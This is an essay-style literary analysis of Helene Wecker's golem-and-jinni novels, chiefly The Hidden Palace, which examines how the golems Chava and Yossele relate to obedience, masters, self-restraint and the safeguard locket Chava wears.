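# Helene Wecker's The Hidden Palace: made beings, obedience and autonomy

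## The novel, the book it follows, and the golem of Jewish legend

*The Hidden Palace* is a historical fantasy novel by the American writer Helene Wecker. Harper published it in June 2021 as the middle book of a trilogy that began with *The Golem and the Jinni* (2013) and ended with *The Gates of Midnight* (2026). Its two main characters live as immigrants in New York in the early 20th century, and neither is human. Chava is a golem, which in Jewish legend is a clay figure brought to life with sacred words to serve or protect its maker or community. Ahmad is a jinni, which in Arab and Muslim tradition is a spirit of fire that can take human or animal form (the plural is jinn, and a female is a jinniyeh). A golem ordinarily has a master, whose commands it carries out. Chava's master died at sea soon after she came to life, and she has had to learn to live without one. *The Hidden Palace* introduces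 a second golem, Yossele, whose master is a young girl named Kreindel.

### How the series began

Wecker grew up in a northern suburb of Chicago and worked in marketing before she went to Columbia University for a master's degree in creative writing. There she began a set of short stories based on her family's history and her husband's. She is Jewish and he is Arab American, and they grew up 45 minutes apart but met only in college. In College Commons' podcast interview *Immigrant “Aliens”* (2022), she recalled being struck repeatedly by how similar their families' experiences of coming to America were.

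The stories did not work. Wecker already knew how they went, and she was writing them in a spare realist style that did not suit her. A friend from her workshop asked why she wasn't writing fantasy, since that was what she read and talked about. So Wecker replaced the Arab American boy and the Jewish American girl with a male golem and a female jinni. By the time the book came out, the golem was a woman and the jinni was a man.

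Wecker found her theme while researching golems and jinn. Tales of jinn and humans nearly always involve capture, and a golem exists to obey a master. Chava, her golem, was therefore made to serve but had no one to serve, while Ahmad, her jinni, was made to be free but had been trapped by a spell. Wecker told College Commons that the pair "average out to the human condition", in which everyone must decide how much to give to others and how much to keep. Chava and Ahmad constantly disagree about this, but they stay close because each is the only one who knows what the other is going through.

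In early drafts, Chava felt less and understood less of what others felt. Wecker said in Bookreporter's *Author Talk* (2013) that this version was closer to Frankenstein's monster or the golem of Prague, and didn't work as a main character. She made Chava more empathic and more like the androids of modern science fiction, naming Lieutenant Commander Data of *Star Trek* and the replicants of *Blade Runner* as examples. Wecker spent seven years on the book and nearly gave it up more than once.

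### The golem of Prague and its older relatives

The Prague story is the best-known golem legend. In *Under the Influence of Golems*, Wecker could not say where she had first heard it and felt she had always known it. In the usual version, neighbours accuse the Jews of Prague of murdering Christian children, and a pogrom, a violent attack on the Jewish quarter, is close. Rabbi Judah Loew, whom Jewish tradition calls the Maharal, shapes a man out of river clay and wakes him with a name of God. The golem cannot speak, but it is immensely strong, obeys the rabbi's orders and guards the quarter. Then it turns violent, and the rabbi's orders no longer stop it. He removes the life-giving word, the golem turns back into clay, and he lays the body in the attic of the synagogue, where legend says it remains.

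Loew was a real scholar who died in 1609, but the earliest known printed versions of the golem story date from the 1830s and 1840s, more than two centuries later. By 1894 the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz had written a short story that ends with the golem lying under cobwebs at the top of the Prague synagogue. It could still help in time of need if anyone remembered the name that would wake it. The best-known version, in which the golem guards the Jews against the charge of murdering Christian children, comes from a book that Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909. The stories are therefore better evidence of what later generations wanted from a golem than of what people believed about Loew in his lifetime.

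The idea of a golem is much older than the Prague story. Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, starts from Psalm 139, where a Hebrew word from the same root as "golem" means something like "my unformed limbs". In the Babylonian Talmud, a sage named Raba creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera. Zera speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that he is a magicians' creature and tells him to return to dust. A 13th-century commentary on the *Sefer Yetsirah*, the "Book of Creation", gives a procedure in which the maker kneads a figure out of virgin earth, buries it, and walks around it 442 times reciting sequences of letters. Walking forward brings the creature to life, and walking backward while reciting the letters in reverse kills it.

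The golem becomes dangerous in a tale about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, which Dauber takes from a 17th-century legal opinion by Elijah's grandson, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi. Elijah's golem wore the name of God on a parchment fixed to its forehead, and the name made it grow larger and stronger. Although it had disobeyed no order, its strength made Elijah afraid of the havoc it might cause, and he tore the parchment off. The golem collapsed like a clod of earth and scratched his face as it fell. For Dauber the scratch is the point of the story, because a maker who borrows divine power is using something that was never within human control. Many tales instead put *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on the golem's forehead, and the usual way to stop it is to rub out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "death".

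Wecker keeps the tradition's magic of words and its fear of a golem's strength. Yossele is the more traditional of her two golems. She described him to College Commons as brutish, crude-looking and unable to talk. Chava reasons, passes for a human being and can talk, unlike the golem in the Talmud who could not answer Rabbi Zera.

### *The Golem and the Jinni*

The first novel is set in 1899 and 1900. Otto Rotfeld, a businessman, wants a wife to take with him to America, so he has Yehudah Schaalman, a corrupt master of Jewish mysticism, make him one out of clay. Rotfeld dies halfway across the Atlantic, and the golem lands in New York knowing almost nothing about people. An old rabbi, Avram Meyer, sees what she is, names her Chava and teaches her to pass as human. In Little Syria, at the southern tip of Manhattan, the tinsmith Boutros Arbeely breaks the seal on an old copper flask and releases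 a jinni whom a desert wizard trapped inside it a thousand years before. The jinni calls himself Ahmad. He and Chava meet by chance one night and become wary friends. She marries the rabbi's nephew, Michael Levy, without telling him her secret. Schaalman then comes to New York in search of eternal life and discovers that he is the desert wizard reborn. The ending, as SuperSummary's *The Golem and the Jinni* describes it, centers on obedience. Schaalman kills Michael, finds a ritual for binding a golem to a new master, and takes Chava's friend Anna hostage. To free Anna, Chava accepts the bond, the link through which a golem senses its master's wishes and obeys them. Schaalman orders her to seal Ahmad in the flask again. Ahmad takes out the command to destroy, the written formula that ends a golem's life, and the two friends fight. Saleh, an ice-cream seller who has followed them, grabs the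 flask and speaks the sealing spell at Schaalman instead. The spell traps the wizard in the flask and breaks his hold on Chava, but the effort kills Saleh.

### *The Hidden Palace*

The sequel came out on June 8, 2021, eight years after the first book, as a 480-page hardcover. Wecker had sold it in 2015 under the working title *The Iron Season*, along with a third novel, and readers at first expected it in 2018. She is a slow writer by her own account, and said in Book Notions' *Q&A With Helene Wecker* (2026) that each of the three books took her five to seven years. *The Hidden Palace* won a National Jewish Book Award.

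The first novel covers about a year and the second covers fifteen, from 1900 to 1915. Wecker wanted the longer span because her subject had moved from the shock of arrival to assimilation, the gradual change after which an immigrant may no longer feel like the person who got off the boat. The city changes too, with new subway lines, the Manhattan Bridge and Pennsylvania Station. The novel presents disasters such as the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire and the sinking of the *Titanic* through their aftermath or a character's memory. Wecker points out that choice in her discussion questions for the Jewish Book Council (2021). She also mentions the prologue, which tells the old tale of the fisherman and the jinni from two very different points of view.

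The main story begins in September 1900 in the desert east of Damascus, in a chapter that the Jewish Book Council printed as an excerpt. Ahmad has come to bury the flask with Schaalman inside it. An iron cuff on his wrist, made by the wizard who captured him, holds him in human form. He can no longer change shape, fly unseen, enter dreams or speak the jinn's own language of flames and wind, which a human tongue cannot pronounce. Iron terrifies other jinn, and two young ones flee at the sight of him. He digs the hole with his bare hands and piles stones over it. When the elders ask where he will go, chained as he is, he says he will go home, meaning New York. Chava is waiting at the pier in October. Since Rotfeld's death she has overheard the fears and desires of everyone near her. Ahmad's thoughts are the only ones in the crowd that she cannot sense, because the iron veils his mind.

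Neither of them sleeps. They walk the city at night, become lovers, quarrel and part. Chava never ages, and she fears that people at the bakery where she works have begun to notice. She leaves, trains at Teachers College and takes a job teaching cooking at the Asylum for Orphaned Hebrews, which Wecker modelled on a real Jewish orphanage in upper Manhattan.

Ahmad, meanwhile, has become Arbeely's partner in the metalworking shop, and he is devastated when Arbeely dies. According to Norquist's (2023) review for Arab America, *The Hidden Palace*, he shuts the business, rips apart the inside of the Amherst, the building the partners had shared, and spends three years there alone, making a palace of iron and glass. This is the hidden palace of the title, or at least the most literal one. Before his capture, Ahmad had a glass palace in the Syrian desert, and the first chapter mentions its remains,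 with walls and spires worn to tatters. He seems to be rebuilding his lost home in the Amherst, partly out of iron, the metal that keeps him from returning to it.

Wecker explained a second sense of the title to College Commons. She said everyone carries a hidden palace inside that no one else can fully know, because no one else has had the same experience of the world. Stories and languages can narrow the gap between two people but not quite close it. This idea fits both a man who responds to grief by locking the door and Chava, who can hear nearly every mind in the city except his.

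### Sophia, Dima, Toby and Kreindel

Several characters in the second book still suffer from what happened in the first. Sophia Winston, a Park Avenue heiress, had a brief affair with Ahmad that left her with a permanent chill, and she shivers even in the desert. She breaks with New York society and goes to the Middle East to look for a cure, with two retired Pinkerton detectives for protection. The Bedouin call her Saffiyah, and she runs into other travellers, including T. E. Lawrence and Gertrude Bell, as Kirkus Reviews' *The Hidden Palace* notes.

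She also meets Dima, a jinniyeh whose tribe has banished her. Dima can touch iron, which other jinn cannot, and she has heard the tale of the iron-bound jinni who lives in America. The young jinn who watched Ahmad dig had started the tale, which spread without his knowledge. Dima offers Sophia a cure but wants something in return. She owes humans nothing and tells Sophia that jinn have allies, enemies and lovers but no friends. When Dima reaches New York, she floats above Washington Square Park, appalled at how many people there are, as a householder might be at an invasion of ants. Wecker added Dima and Yossele so that Ahmad and Chava could see in them how far they had changed. She found Dima and Yossele among the hardest characters she had written because they are so unlike people.

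Toby Blumberg is Anna's son. She was pregnant with him the night Schaalman held her hostage, and he has persistent nightmares about a wicked magician he cannot identify. Anna will not talk about the past, and Toby grows curious about her old friends. He works as a Western Union messenger. The job interested Wecker because the uniform cap let a poor boy into any building in the city, including City Hall, while hardly anyone looked at him.

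Kreindel Altschul is new to the series. Her father, a poor Orthodox rabbi, builds a golem named Yossele in response to the 1905 pogroms in Odessa. When he dies, Kreindel is orphaned and becomes the golem's master. She hides Yossele in the basement of the orphanage where Chava later teaches.

These strands meet in New York in 1915. Yossele is destroyed, and Kreindel is still grieving for him years later, according to the publisher's summary in LitStack's *Spotlight on “The Gates of Midnight” by Helene Wecker*. Ahmad's neighbours believe that he has died in a fire. Fire cannot kill a jinni, as Blumberg-Kason (2026) points out in *The Gates of Midnight*, a review of the third novel, so he has to hide to keep his nature secret. Near the end, Chava thinks of the two of them, "We could have tried harder." When the third book opens in 1930, she is looking after an empty house in Brooklyn, he is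 an architect in Chicago, and they talk by telephone every night. A passer-by has dug up the flask in the desert, and Schaalman is again trying to reach Chava and bind her to his will.

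## How Chava was made to obey, and how she lives without a master

Otto Rotfeld asked for an obedient wife, though he did not need to. Wecker (2013), in *The Golem and the Djinni*, the British edition of the first novel, sets his conversation with Yehudah Schaalman in a forest shack near Konin, the town where Rotfeld inherited a furniture business and ruined it within five years. Women avoid him, and the matchmakers have given up. He tells Schaalman that he wants a female golem that can pass for human, and the old man laughs. Schaalman says a golem is a "lumbering, unthinking slave", good for protection and brute force. He says that to pass for human it would need realistic joints and muscles, and at least enough self-awareness to hold a conversation.

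Much of Chava's later trouble starts with that last requirement. A wife has to talk to the neighbours, which takes more of a mind than a golem hidden in a cellar needs. Wecker told McGovern (2022), in *OFF-TOPIC (45)*, a panel discussion among writers of golem stories, that her decision to make Chava a wife had many consequences. Chava has to go out in public in daylight and be clever enough to avoid detection.

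When Schaalman asks what temperament Rotfeld would like his golem to have, Rotfeld thinks hard and says he wants her to be obedient. Schaalman replies impatiently that every golem is obedient: "Whatever you command her, she'll do. She won't even wish otherwise." He is promising more than obedience. A prisoner can follow every order and hate it, so his guard has to keep watching him, but Rotfeld's golem won't want to disobey.

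Since the golem will be obedient anyway, Rotfeld has to think what else he wants. He asks for curiosity because he remembers his younger sister, a child full of questions who drowned at twelve and was the only person who had ever really mattered to him. He adds intelligence, because he can't stand a silly woman, and propriety, because he wants a gentleman's wife. Schaalman, who had expected a request for motherly kindness or sexual appetite, wonders whether Rotfeld knows what he is asking for and promises only to try.

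Schaalman then warns Rotfeld that "a creature can only be altered so far from its basic nature." Under her good manners, she will still be a golem, with the strength of a dozen men. She will protect Rotfeld without thinking, and she will harm others to do it. Schaalman says every golem has eventually run amok, turning to violence its master could no longer stop, so Rotfeld must be ready to destroy her. He writes two commands on a slip of paper, one to bring her to life and one to destroy her, and puts the slip in an oilskin envelope. Rotfeld leaves for the docks with the envelope in his pocket and his bride in a crate.

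### One night with a master

Schaalman advises Rotfeld to leave the crate shut until he reaches America. He warns that Chava might be disoriented at first, and that if the other passengers found out what she was, they would throw her and Rotfeld overboard. Rotfeld waits until two nights after Hamburg. The pain in his side is getting worse, he cannot sleep, and he realizes he has seen no proof that she works. He searches the hold for nearly two hours before he finds the crate, then sounds out the command to wake her.

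Chava's senses wake first. She then realizes that she has a body, and then that the man breathing beside her is Rotfeld, her master and "her entire purpose". She opens her eyes because he wants her to, before he has said a word. The bond therefore makes her obey his wants as well as his spoken orders. She also feels a dull ache that echoes his, so the bond carries sensation too.

When Rotfeld collapses and whispers "Help me", she feels the command with sudden force. She picks him up as if he were a boy and carries him to the steerage deck. A doctor among the passengers presses on his abdomen, Rotfeld screams, and she snatches the doctor's hand away. Rotfeld tells her the man is there to help.

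That remark saves two lives later the same night. The ship's surgeon and his assistant cut Rotfeld open while Chava stands behind them, her hands clenching. Wecker writes that any lesser creation would have throttled both men as soon as their knives touched him. Chava remembers what Rotfeld told her about the first doctor, and that the first doctor had sent him here. From one sentence about a different man, she works out without being ordered that she should spare the surgeon, though a golem's nature pushes her to attack. Rotfeld had asked for her to be intelligent because silly women annoyed him, and that intelligence lets her restrain herself on her first night.

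Chava's master dies anyway, of a burst appendix, at 2:48 in the morning. She reaches for him in her mind and finds no needs or desires there, and then the last of their connection breaks.

### Five hundred passengers

Chava touches the dead man's face and hears the surgeon's unspoken wish, *Please stop that*. When he speaks, she finds she understands his English. At the door to steerage she hears the wishes and fears of five hundred people at once. They want to sleep, to go home, or for a neighbour to stop snoring. She runs up to the empty main deck and sits in the rain until morning.

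Wecker explains that Chava feels other people's wants because her mind, no longer guided by Rotfeld's commands, reaches out for a substitute. These wants lack "the driving force of commands" because she isn't bound to the people who have them. But she still feels how urgent each one is, and her limbs twitch to respond, as if a small hand were plucking at her sleeve. Rotfeld's death ended her compulsion to obey but not her readiness to serve, which is no longer directed at any one person.

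The next day she considers following his body into the sea, but lets two men draw her back from the rail and goes down to hide in her crate. She still senses the strongest desires there. A little girl in steerage has lost her toy horse. A man in second class, three days without a drink and trying to make a fresh start, can think of nothing but brandy. Chava feels both desires as the same kind of tug, although finding the horse would help the girl and fetching the brandy would ruin the man. In a 2013 interview with Publishers Weekly, Wecker said that sensing people's desires and fears gives her golem "insight, but not understanding". A creature that gave people whatever they wanted could do a lot of harm without malice. Chava stays in the crate only out of caution, because she remembers how suspicious the passengers on deck had been. She has not yet formed a view on whether the man should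 have brandy.

When the ship sights land, the passengers all get their wish at once, and Chava, down in the hold, feels a blissful relief. She comes up on deck and briefly mistakes the Statue of Liberty for another golem. Seeing a constructed woman whom people love and respect gives her something like hope. In her blog essay *Statues and Golems*, Wecker called the statue "the ultimate American golem" because each arriving immigrant filled it with new hopes and fears, though unlike Chava it cannot hear them.

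Then an officer finds that Chava has no ticket and takes her by the arm. He threatens to use force, but she can tell that he doesn't want to. Most of all, he wants her to disappear. "Here, finally, was a desire she could gratify", Wecker writes, and Chava breaks his grip, vaults the rail, sinks into the Hudson and walks ashore along the bottom. This is the first time she chooses among the wants around her, and she picks the one that gets her out of trouble. The leap serves both the officer and Chava, and much of her later life is hard to interpret because her actions again serve others and herself at once.

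### Passing, work and the locket

On land Chava lives under several restraints, and the most constant is the need to pass as human. Wecker told McGovern's panel that she realised only later how much she had burdened Chava by giving her enormous strength and a capacity for "total violence" at a time when people expected women to be frail. Any display of that strength could expose her, so she has to hold it back all day.

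Chava also has her work at Radzin's Bakery, where she is lead baker by the start of the sequel. The job seems to suit her, because the customers' wants are small and she can satisfy most of them across the counter. In *Happy Jewish Heritage Month*, student interviewers Washington and Johnston (2022) asked Wecker how her characters would get on at Carleton College, where she had studied. Wecker said Chava would be the rare student who could study for hours in the library without falling asleep, and that she would move into one of the campus houses and cook for everyone. The exchange was playful, but it is telling that Wecker imagines Chava feeding people even when she has no obligations.

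Chava also wears a locket containing the command that would destroy her. The sailors had given her a pouch with everything Rotfeld was carrying when he died, presumably including Schaalman's slip of paper. In a public conversation that Schwartz moderated and later printed in *Robots Get Religion* (2023), Wecker called the locket Chava's "fail-safe switch" and her "way of allowing herself to be in the world". Chava feels like too much of a threat without the locket, which lets someone remove her from the world if need be.

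An engineer might object to calling the locket a fail-safe, because a fail-safe device goes to a safe state by itself when something breaks, whereas the locket works only if someone gets the paper and uses the words. The first novel shows how easily that can go wrong. After Chava nearly kills a man and loses consciousness, Ahmad looks inside the locket and pockets the paper. She wakes horrified and blames him for making her forget her caution, and they part. According to Shmoop's *The Golem and the Jinni Chapter 19 Summary*, she then decides to destroy herself, finds the locket empty, and goes to Michael Levy to propose marriage. Having lost one safeguard, she looks for another in the role of wife, which is what Rotfeld ordered her to be.

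The locket matters again in the final fight, after Schaalman has bound Chava to him. According to Shmoop's *The Golem and the Jinni Chapter 29 Summary*, Ahmad snatches the chain from her neck and she flings him into a mirrored column. She is about to kill Saleh when Ahmad recovers and tackles her, and Saleh grabs the flask and speaks the words from the locket. In SuperSummary's version, he speaks the spell that seals the flask, which would explain why Chava survives. The locket is dangerous to reach because the golem it would be used to stop is wearing it. Her year of practicing restraint has no effect once she has a master again.

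Chava seems to keep the locket after that. In late 2022, more than a year after *The Hidden Palace* came out, Wecker still spoke of it to Schwartz as something Chava wears "all the time". But the safeguard depends on people who know what Chava is and would act. By the time of the sequel, Michael is dead, and Anna, who has seen Chava's strength, has avoided her for years. Chava does not age. While writing the third novel, Wecker told McGovern that a creature who might be functionally immortal and is out in the world is "a bomb waiting to go off".

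### From the bakery to the classroom

Not ageing is a practical problem too. Wecker suggested to Washington and Johnston that Chava and Ahmad might one day have to vanish for twenty years and come back as their own children, under slightly different names. In *The Hidden Palace*, Chava takes the less drastic step of changing jobs. She leaves the bakery for Teachers College, which gives her special admission, and then goes to work at the orphanage.

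Chava's job interview bears on the question of her obedience. She explains that she first taught the other bakers by rote, then remembered how clear everything had become to her once she understood yeast, and began teaching them the chemistry of baking instead. Marion Deeds, one of three reviewers who share Fantasy Literature's *The Hidden Palace by Helene Wecker*, found this the most magical moment in a book full of magic.

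A student taught by rote obeys much as Schaalman promised Rotfeld that Chava would. The student follows the steps because someone gave them, and has no grounds for wanting to do otherwise. But a baker who knows what yeast does can work out why a loaf failed and change the recipe. Chava was made to take orders, and she has stopped giving them in her classroom, the one place where she has authority.

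All this could be read as the old urge in a better setting. A classroom of orphans has many needs, and teaching is a respectable way to spend the day meeting them. Chava would then be responding to other people's needs as she did in the crate, except that she can now act on the needs she senses. Another of the Fantasy Literature reviewers was delighted by her dedication as a teacher, though that dedication might be expected of a golem.

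In Deeds's account of the yeast, Chava changes her method because she remembers what understanding was like for her and wants the bakers to have it too, not because she senses that they want chemistry. She is judging what is good for people, a judgement she lacked on the ship, where brandy and a toy horse pulled at her equally.

An awkward reply is that curiosity was on Rotfeld's list, so if Chava loves understanding things, it is because a customer asked for it. A similar puzzle came up when Schwartz, moderating the conversation, wondered whether free will begins when a made being starts asking the questions. The critic Judith Shulevitz answered that one could say even Adam and Eve "were programmed to ask questions". With Chava this is almost literally true. But the origin of her curiosity can't settle whether it is hers, because people don't choose their curiosity either, and by that test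 almost no one's would be their own.

Wecker offered a more useful test in the same conversation, when she distinguished a command from a commandment. The test is whether the one who obeys is able to stop. A robot could keep Judaism's commandments perfectly, but that would be programming and not belief. People, she said, decide whether to keep them, and "could always stop without our brains exploding".

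When Chava is bound to a master, she cannot stop obeying and doesn't even wish to. Without the bond, she has been able to resist the pull of other people's wishes since her first day, when she lay in the crate and did not act on them. She later gives up the bakery. By 1930, in the third novel, she lives in an empty house and remains "half-withdrawn" from the world, in the words of *The Golem & the Jinni Trilogy*, the series page on Helene Wecker's website. She hopes to make a refuge there for other magical beings, according to the publisher's summary in LitStack. She still wants to look after others, but nobody is asking her for a refuge, and the plan appears to be her own. On this evidence she now acts on that urge by choice, though she would lose the choice if anyone bound her again. Schaalman needed only one spell to make her carry out his wishes instead of weighing other people's.

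Some of Chava's freedom comes from the needs of storytelling. Wecker told Schwartz that a main character has to have free will, then corrected herself, saying that perhaps another writer could manage without it, but she couldn't, because the choices and the stakes would stop working. Her models include Data, the *Star Trek* android who serves as a starship officer and wants to become more human, and the replicants of *Blade Runner*, artificial people built for labour, some of whom escape. The replicants' makers limited them to a four-year life as a safeguard, whereas Chava fastens her safeguard around her own neck. All three stories begin with a made being who already wants something, so Chava's story can't show whether a creature built only to obey would ever come to want anything.

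### Ahmad's opposite problem

An iron cuff confines Ahmad, and he would be free again if someone could remove it. Nobody could free Chava this way, because her readiness to serve is part of what she is. "We're our natures, you and I," she tells him in the first novel. Gillenwater, in *The Golem and the Jinni, by Helene Wecker*, takes the book's main question from that line, asking what it would mean to change one's nature.

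In the sequel Ahmad still wears the cuff, but he has changed a good deal. Deeds reads Dima as the conventional jinni, passionate and selfish, who shows how far Ahmad has moved from that, "although he doesn't see it". He has become a partner in a shop and grieves for a friend, and no spell made him do either. Chava has moved in the opposite direction, from living only by one man's wishes to having some of her own. Wecker told Bookreporter that she never really decided to give the two of them strong wills. She thought they developed them because each was bound, limited and living in an unnatural state.

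Ahmad is also the one person whose wants Chava cannot hear. She feels the pull of everyone else's wants before they speak, and has to work out whether she agrees with them or is only responding to that pull. Because Ahmad has to tell her what he wants, she can consider it and tell him when she thinks he is wrong.

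## Yossele, the second golem, and the girl who commands him

The second golem exists because Rabbi Avram Meyer tried to control the first, Chava, whom he took in when she landed in New York. He searched his five ancient books of secret knowledge for a way to do it, and the work slowly drained his strength and hastened his death. His nephew then gave Meyer's whole library, including the five books, to a charity. In the first chapter of *The Hidden Palace*, the charity needs a specialist to sort the collection, and in February 1900 it writes to Lev Altschul, an Orthodox rabbi known for his Talmudic scholarship.

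Altschul nearly refuses because he regards Reform Judaism, the modernising movement behind the uptown charities, as an enemy second only to the Russian tsar. He is especially horrified by the Asylum for Orphaned Hebrews, a huge Reform orphanage that, as he sees it, steals poor Orthodox children and makes them forget their families, their Yiddish and their traditions. He has a baby daughter, Kreindel, whose mother died of a fever after the birth. He married mainly to fulfil a commandment, and he pays young mothers in his tenement to look after the child. He goes anyway, because he can't resist a dead scholar's library.

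Altschul can barely read the five books, but he makes out theories and experiments that tradition forbids to all but the holiest sages. He first asks the charity to send the books to the chief rabbi of Vilna, in Lithuania, but its Mr. Fleischman refuses to pay for the shipping. Altschul carries them home on the elevated railway, wraps them in a prayer shawl and pushes them under his bed in an old suitcase. For months he leaves them alone. He suspects that they killed Meyer, and pictures a man blundering through spells beyond his abilities. A few years later he tries one of the spells himself.

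The 1905 pogroms in Odessa convince the rabbi to make a golem that can defend the Jews of eastern Europe against their oppressors, although he is in poor health and, as Fantasy Literature points out, lacks the skill of the magician who made Chava. A reader's review on LibraryThing describes him as obsessed with the project and says that he eventually lets Kreindel help. She is about seven when the pogroms break out. Starkston, in *Review of The Hidden Palace by Helene Wecker*, quotes a passage in which another child might have asked the rabbi why he no longer talks to her, but Kreindel knows that "one couldn't solve a mystery by merely asking questions." He may give her more attention while she helps with the golem than he ever has before.

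They name the golem Yossele, a Yiddish pet form of Joseph. Yudl Rosenberg gave the golem of Prague the same name in his 1909 book, in which the golem protects Jews from blood libel. The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew* notes that Jews near Prague had faced a real blood libel case a decade before the book. Wecker's rabbi and Rosenberg are both responding to the persecutions of the same few years.

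When Altschul dies, Kreindel becomes Yossele's master. She goes to the Asylum for Orphaned Hebrews in upper Manhattan, the institution her father hated most. Yossele, who was meant to be a weapon in eastern Europe, goes with her, hides in the basement and guards her.

Kreindel grows into a stubborn teenager there. She resists a new name and keeps up some of her Orthodox practice, but holds surprisingly modern views on women's education and married names. When Chava arrives to teach cooking in her home economics class, Kreindel recognizes her because, as Kirkus Reviews (2021) puts it, she "knows a golem when she sees one". Chava also comes across Kreindel with Yossele, the massive golem who does whatever the girl wants. Each now knows a secret that could ruin the other.

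### The two golems compared

Rotfeld wanted Chava for himself, whereas Altschul makes Yossele for a whole people. In the conversation that Schwartz moderated, Wecker said that golems exist to protect some humans, "which at some point has to involve harming other humans." Yossele is made to do this, and BookPage describes him as ready to kill anyone to protect his maker. Chava is also able to kill, but nobody wanted her for that purpose.

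Yossele is enormous and has to stay out of sight, whereas Chava, though somewhat tall and awkward, otherwise looks like any other woman on the street. Wecker told McGovern's panel that with him she could finally write the "hulking-clay-dude-in-the-basement", which she found liberating in one way and "totally constraining" in another. A character who can't leave the cellar can't appear in many scenes, and at least one reviewer wanted more of him. Hiding also limits what he can learn, because he has only one girl for company, while Chava has spent years among customers, neighbours and pupils. Starkston remarks that neither Yossele nor Dima has learned the hard lessons that Chava and Ahmad have.

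Yossele can't speak, and reviewers disagree about what goes on inside him. BookPage calls him "no more than raw, animated clay." But Matthue Roth's review for the Jewish Book Council describes a New World golem with a different mission from Chava's and "a similar existential crisis", which would require some kind of self.

Even a more skilled magician than Altschul, working with the same purpose, might have made a golem as crude as Yossele. Schaalman gave Chava her mind only because the order was for a wife.

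Chava and Yossele also differ in their bonds to a master. Rotfeld's death left Chava to choose among the wants of everyone around her. Yossele loses his maker, but Kreindel becomes his next master, so he can keep serving one person and never has to weigh different people's wishes against each other.

Responsibility for the harm each golem can do falls on different people. While Chava is free, it is largely hers, and she accepts it by wearing the means of her own destruction around her neck. When Schaalman commanded her, it was his. Yossele has no such restraint, so the responsibility must lie with the people behind him. Kreindel gives the orders, but she was a small child when she helped to build him, and she didn't choose to become an orphan with a golem. Altschul was an adult who suspected what the books could do and went ahead with his daughter's help. Most of the blame is surely his,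 though he is no longer there to accept it or prevent any harm.

### A child in command

The publisher's description on LibraryThing presents Yossele as Kreindel's "only friend and protector." He can protect her, but it is doubtful that he can be her friend, because a friend is able to say no and he isn't.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Yossele proves helpful to the rabbi's daughter, Kreindel, once she is in the orphanage. The Asylum aims to turn her into a different sort of Jew and a different sort of American, and Yossele is what remains of her home. Having him downstairs probably makes it easier for her to refuse a new name. In her discussion questions for the Jewish Book Council, Wecker asks how Kreindel's stay might have gone if Yossele had not come with her. Perhaps she would have given in sooner, though she might also have had to make friends.

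*The Keeper*, a graphic novel by Tananarive Due, Steven Barnes and the artist Marco Finnegan, has a similar situation. An orphaned girl inherits a supernatural guardian, and McGovern suggests that the guardian may be keeping her from a more sheltering community. Wecker read the book before the panel and kept expecting the word "golem" to appear. It never did, but she saw the same ideas: protection across generations, help for someone powerless, and a creature that turns against the wishes of the person who animates it.

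Kreindel's temper may be a greater danger than her loneliness. If Yossele senses her unspoken wants through their bond, as Chava sensed Rotfeld's, an angry child's momentary wish to hurt a bully or a matron would be enough to make him do it. Adults make bad masters too, as Schaalman shows, but a child has had less practice controlling what she wants. Yossele probably also lacks the judgement that made Chava spare the ship's surgeon.

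While the sequel was in progress, Wecker (2016) wrote *Golem and a Little Girl*, a short essay for the catalogue of an exhibition in Berlin. It appears with a still from Paul Wegener's silent film *The Golem* (1920), in which a little girl stops the rampaging golem by pulling the amulet off his chest. Wecker distrusts the comfort in stories where a child's innocence saves everyone. She begins with a woman who says that children are naturally wise and could repair the world, while her own son and daughter shriek at each other outside the window. "The monsters we have built will not be toppled by innocence," Wecker writes. Wecker prays that her own children will fight those monsters and win, but she wonders what monsters they will create in the attempt.

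Kreindel fits that worry closely. She is clever, brave and badly treated, but her innocence doesn't make Yossele any safer. She helps to make a killer because her father has told her, with some reason, that their people need one.

### A weapon and a slave

In November 2022 the website HiLobrow published McGovern's panel, in which nine writers, artists and editors discussed what golems mean now. The playwright Edward Einhorn saw in the Prague legend a helpless community's wish for strength, along with a suspicion that strength is not the answer. The comics editor Chris Stevens saw the legend as almost the opposite of a wish come true, because even in their own myth the Jews couldn't have things work out.

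Wecker saw in the golem "a desire for power, and at the same time an absolute distrust of power." People who have often suffered violence want to be able to fight back, but they also know what power does to those who have it. They also have to decide what to do with the golem afterward. Wecker said it can't stay in the attic forever, because it will eventually wake up, and then "it will be like a nuclear arms race." Yet a people may need the weapon to survive, and she called that the paradox.

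The situation Wecker describes sounds more like a stockpile, which stays dangerous after the war is over, than an arms race. In an arms race each side builds because the other does, and the enemies of the Prague Jews have no golem. *The Hidden Palace* does show something like proliferation, though, because the books Meyer turns to in order to contain one golem also give Altschul the means to make another.

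Altschul makes Yossele to defend his people against their oppressors. Barnes told the panel that he would love to see a story that asks why, if magic exists, oppressed peoples didn't use it this way. A historical novel can hardly let Altschul succeed, because the pogroms happened. Wecker has the same difficulty with Chava, and told the panel she would not bring her up to the present day because the Holocaust is "just sitting there in the middle." Chava would either save everyone, which would be a fantasy that did no service to history, or stand by and watch, which Wecker could not write. Wecker said the facts of history force a writer to tell "a much more personal story." Yossele's story is a good example, because he ends up defending Kreindel instead of a people.

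The golem is also a slave, and some of the panel read it that way. Wecker later told Schwartz that a number of the writers were Black and "very much identified with the slavery aspect" of the legend, in which a master creates a servant and is then terrified of it. In the published discussion, most of this argument comes from John Jennings, whose graphic novel *Blue Hand Mojo* has a golem made of Mississippi mud. He said one could consider Black people golems, because certain white people pour their hopes and fears into an idea of Blackness. He called the stereotype itself a golem, which the Black subject is always trying to get out of. When Wecker asked whether he meant the servant you create and are afraid of, he said yes.

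Jennings is talking about an image that some people force on others who already have lives of their own, while a golem has no life until somebody wants a servant. In both cases, the master is afraid. Schwartz suggested that this is because he knows he has done wrong, and Wecker agreed. She said that whoever makes a golem now has to "be the tyrant and to control it", and that for anyone with a moral sense "that is an untenable position."

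Meyer was in a similar position, since he grew to care for Chava and wore himself out looking for a way to control her. Kreindel is in it before she is old enough to understand it. She is a tyrant if she keeps commanding Yossele, however fond of him she is, but if she stops, a creature that can kill is loose in a building full of children. She can't ask him whether he minds. If BookPage is right and he is only clay, perhaps she can't wrong him, and the comparison with slavery suits Chava better, since she has a mind of her own and Schaalman took control of it.

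Kreindel's command ends with Yossele's destruction. In 1930, she is still grieving for him.

### *The Gates of Midnight*

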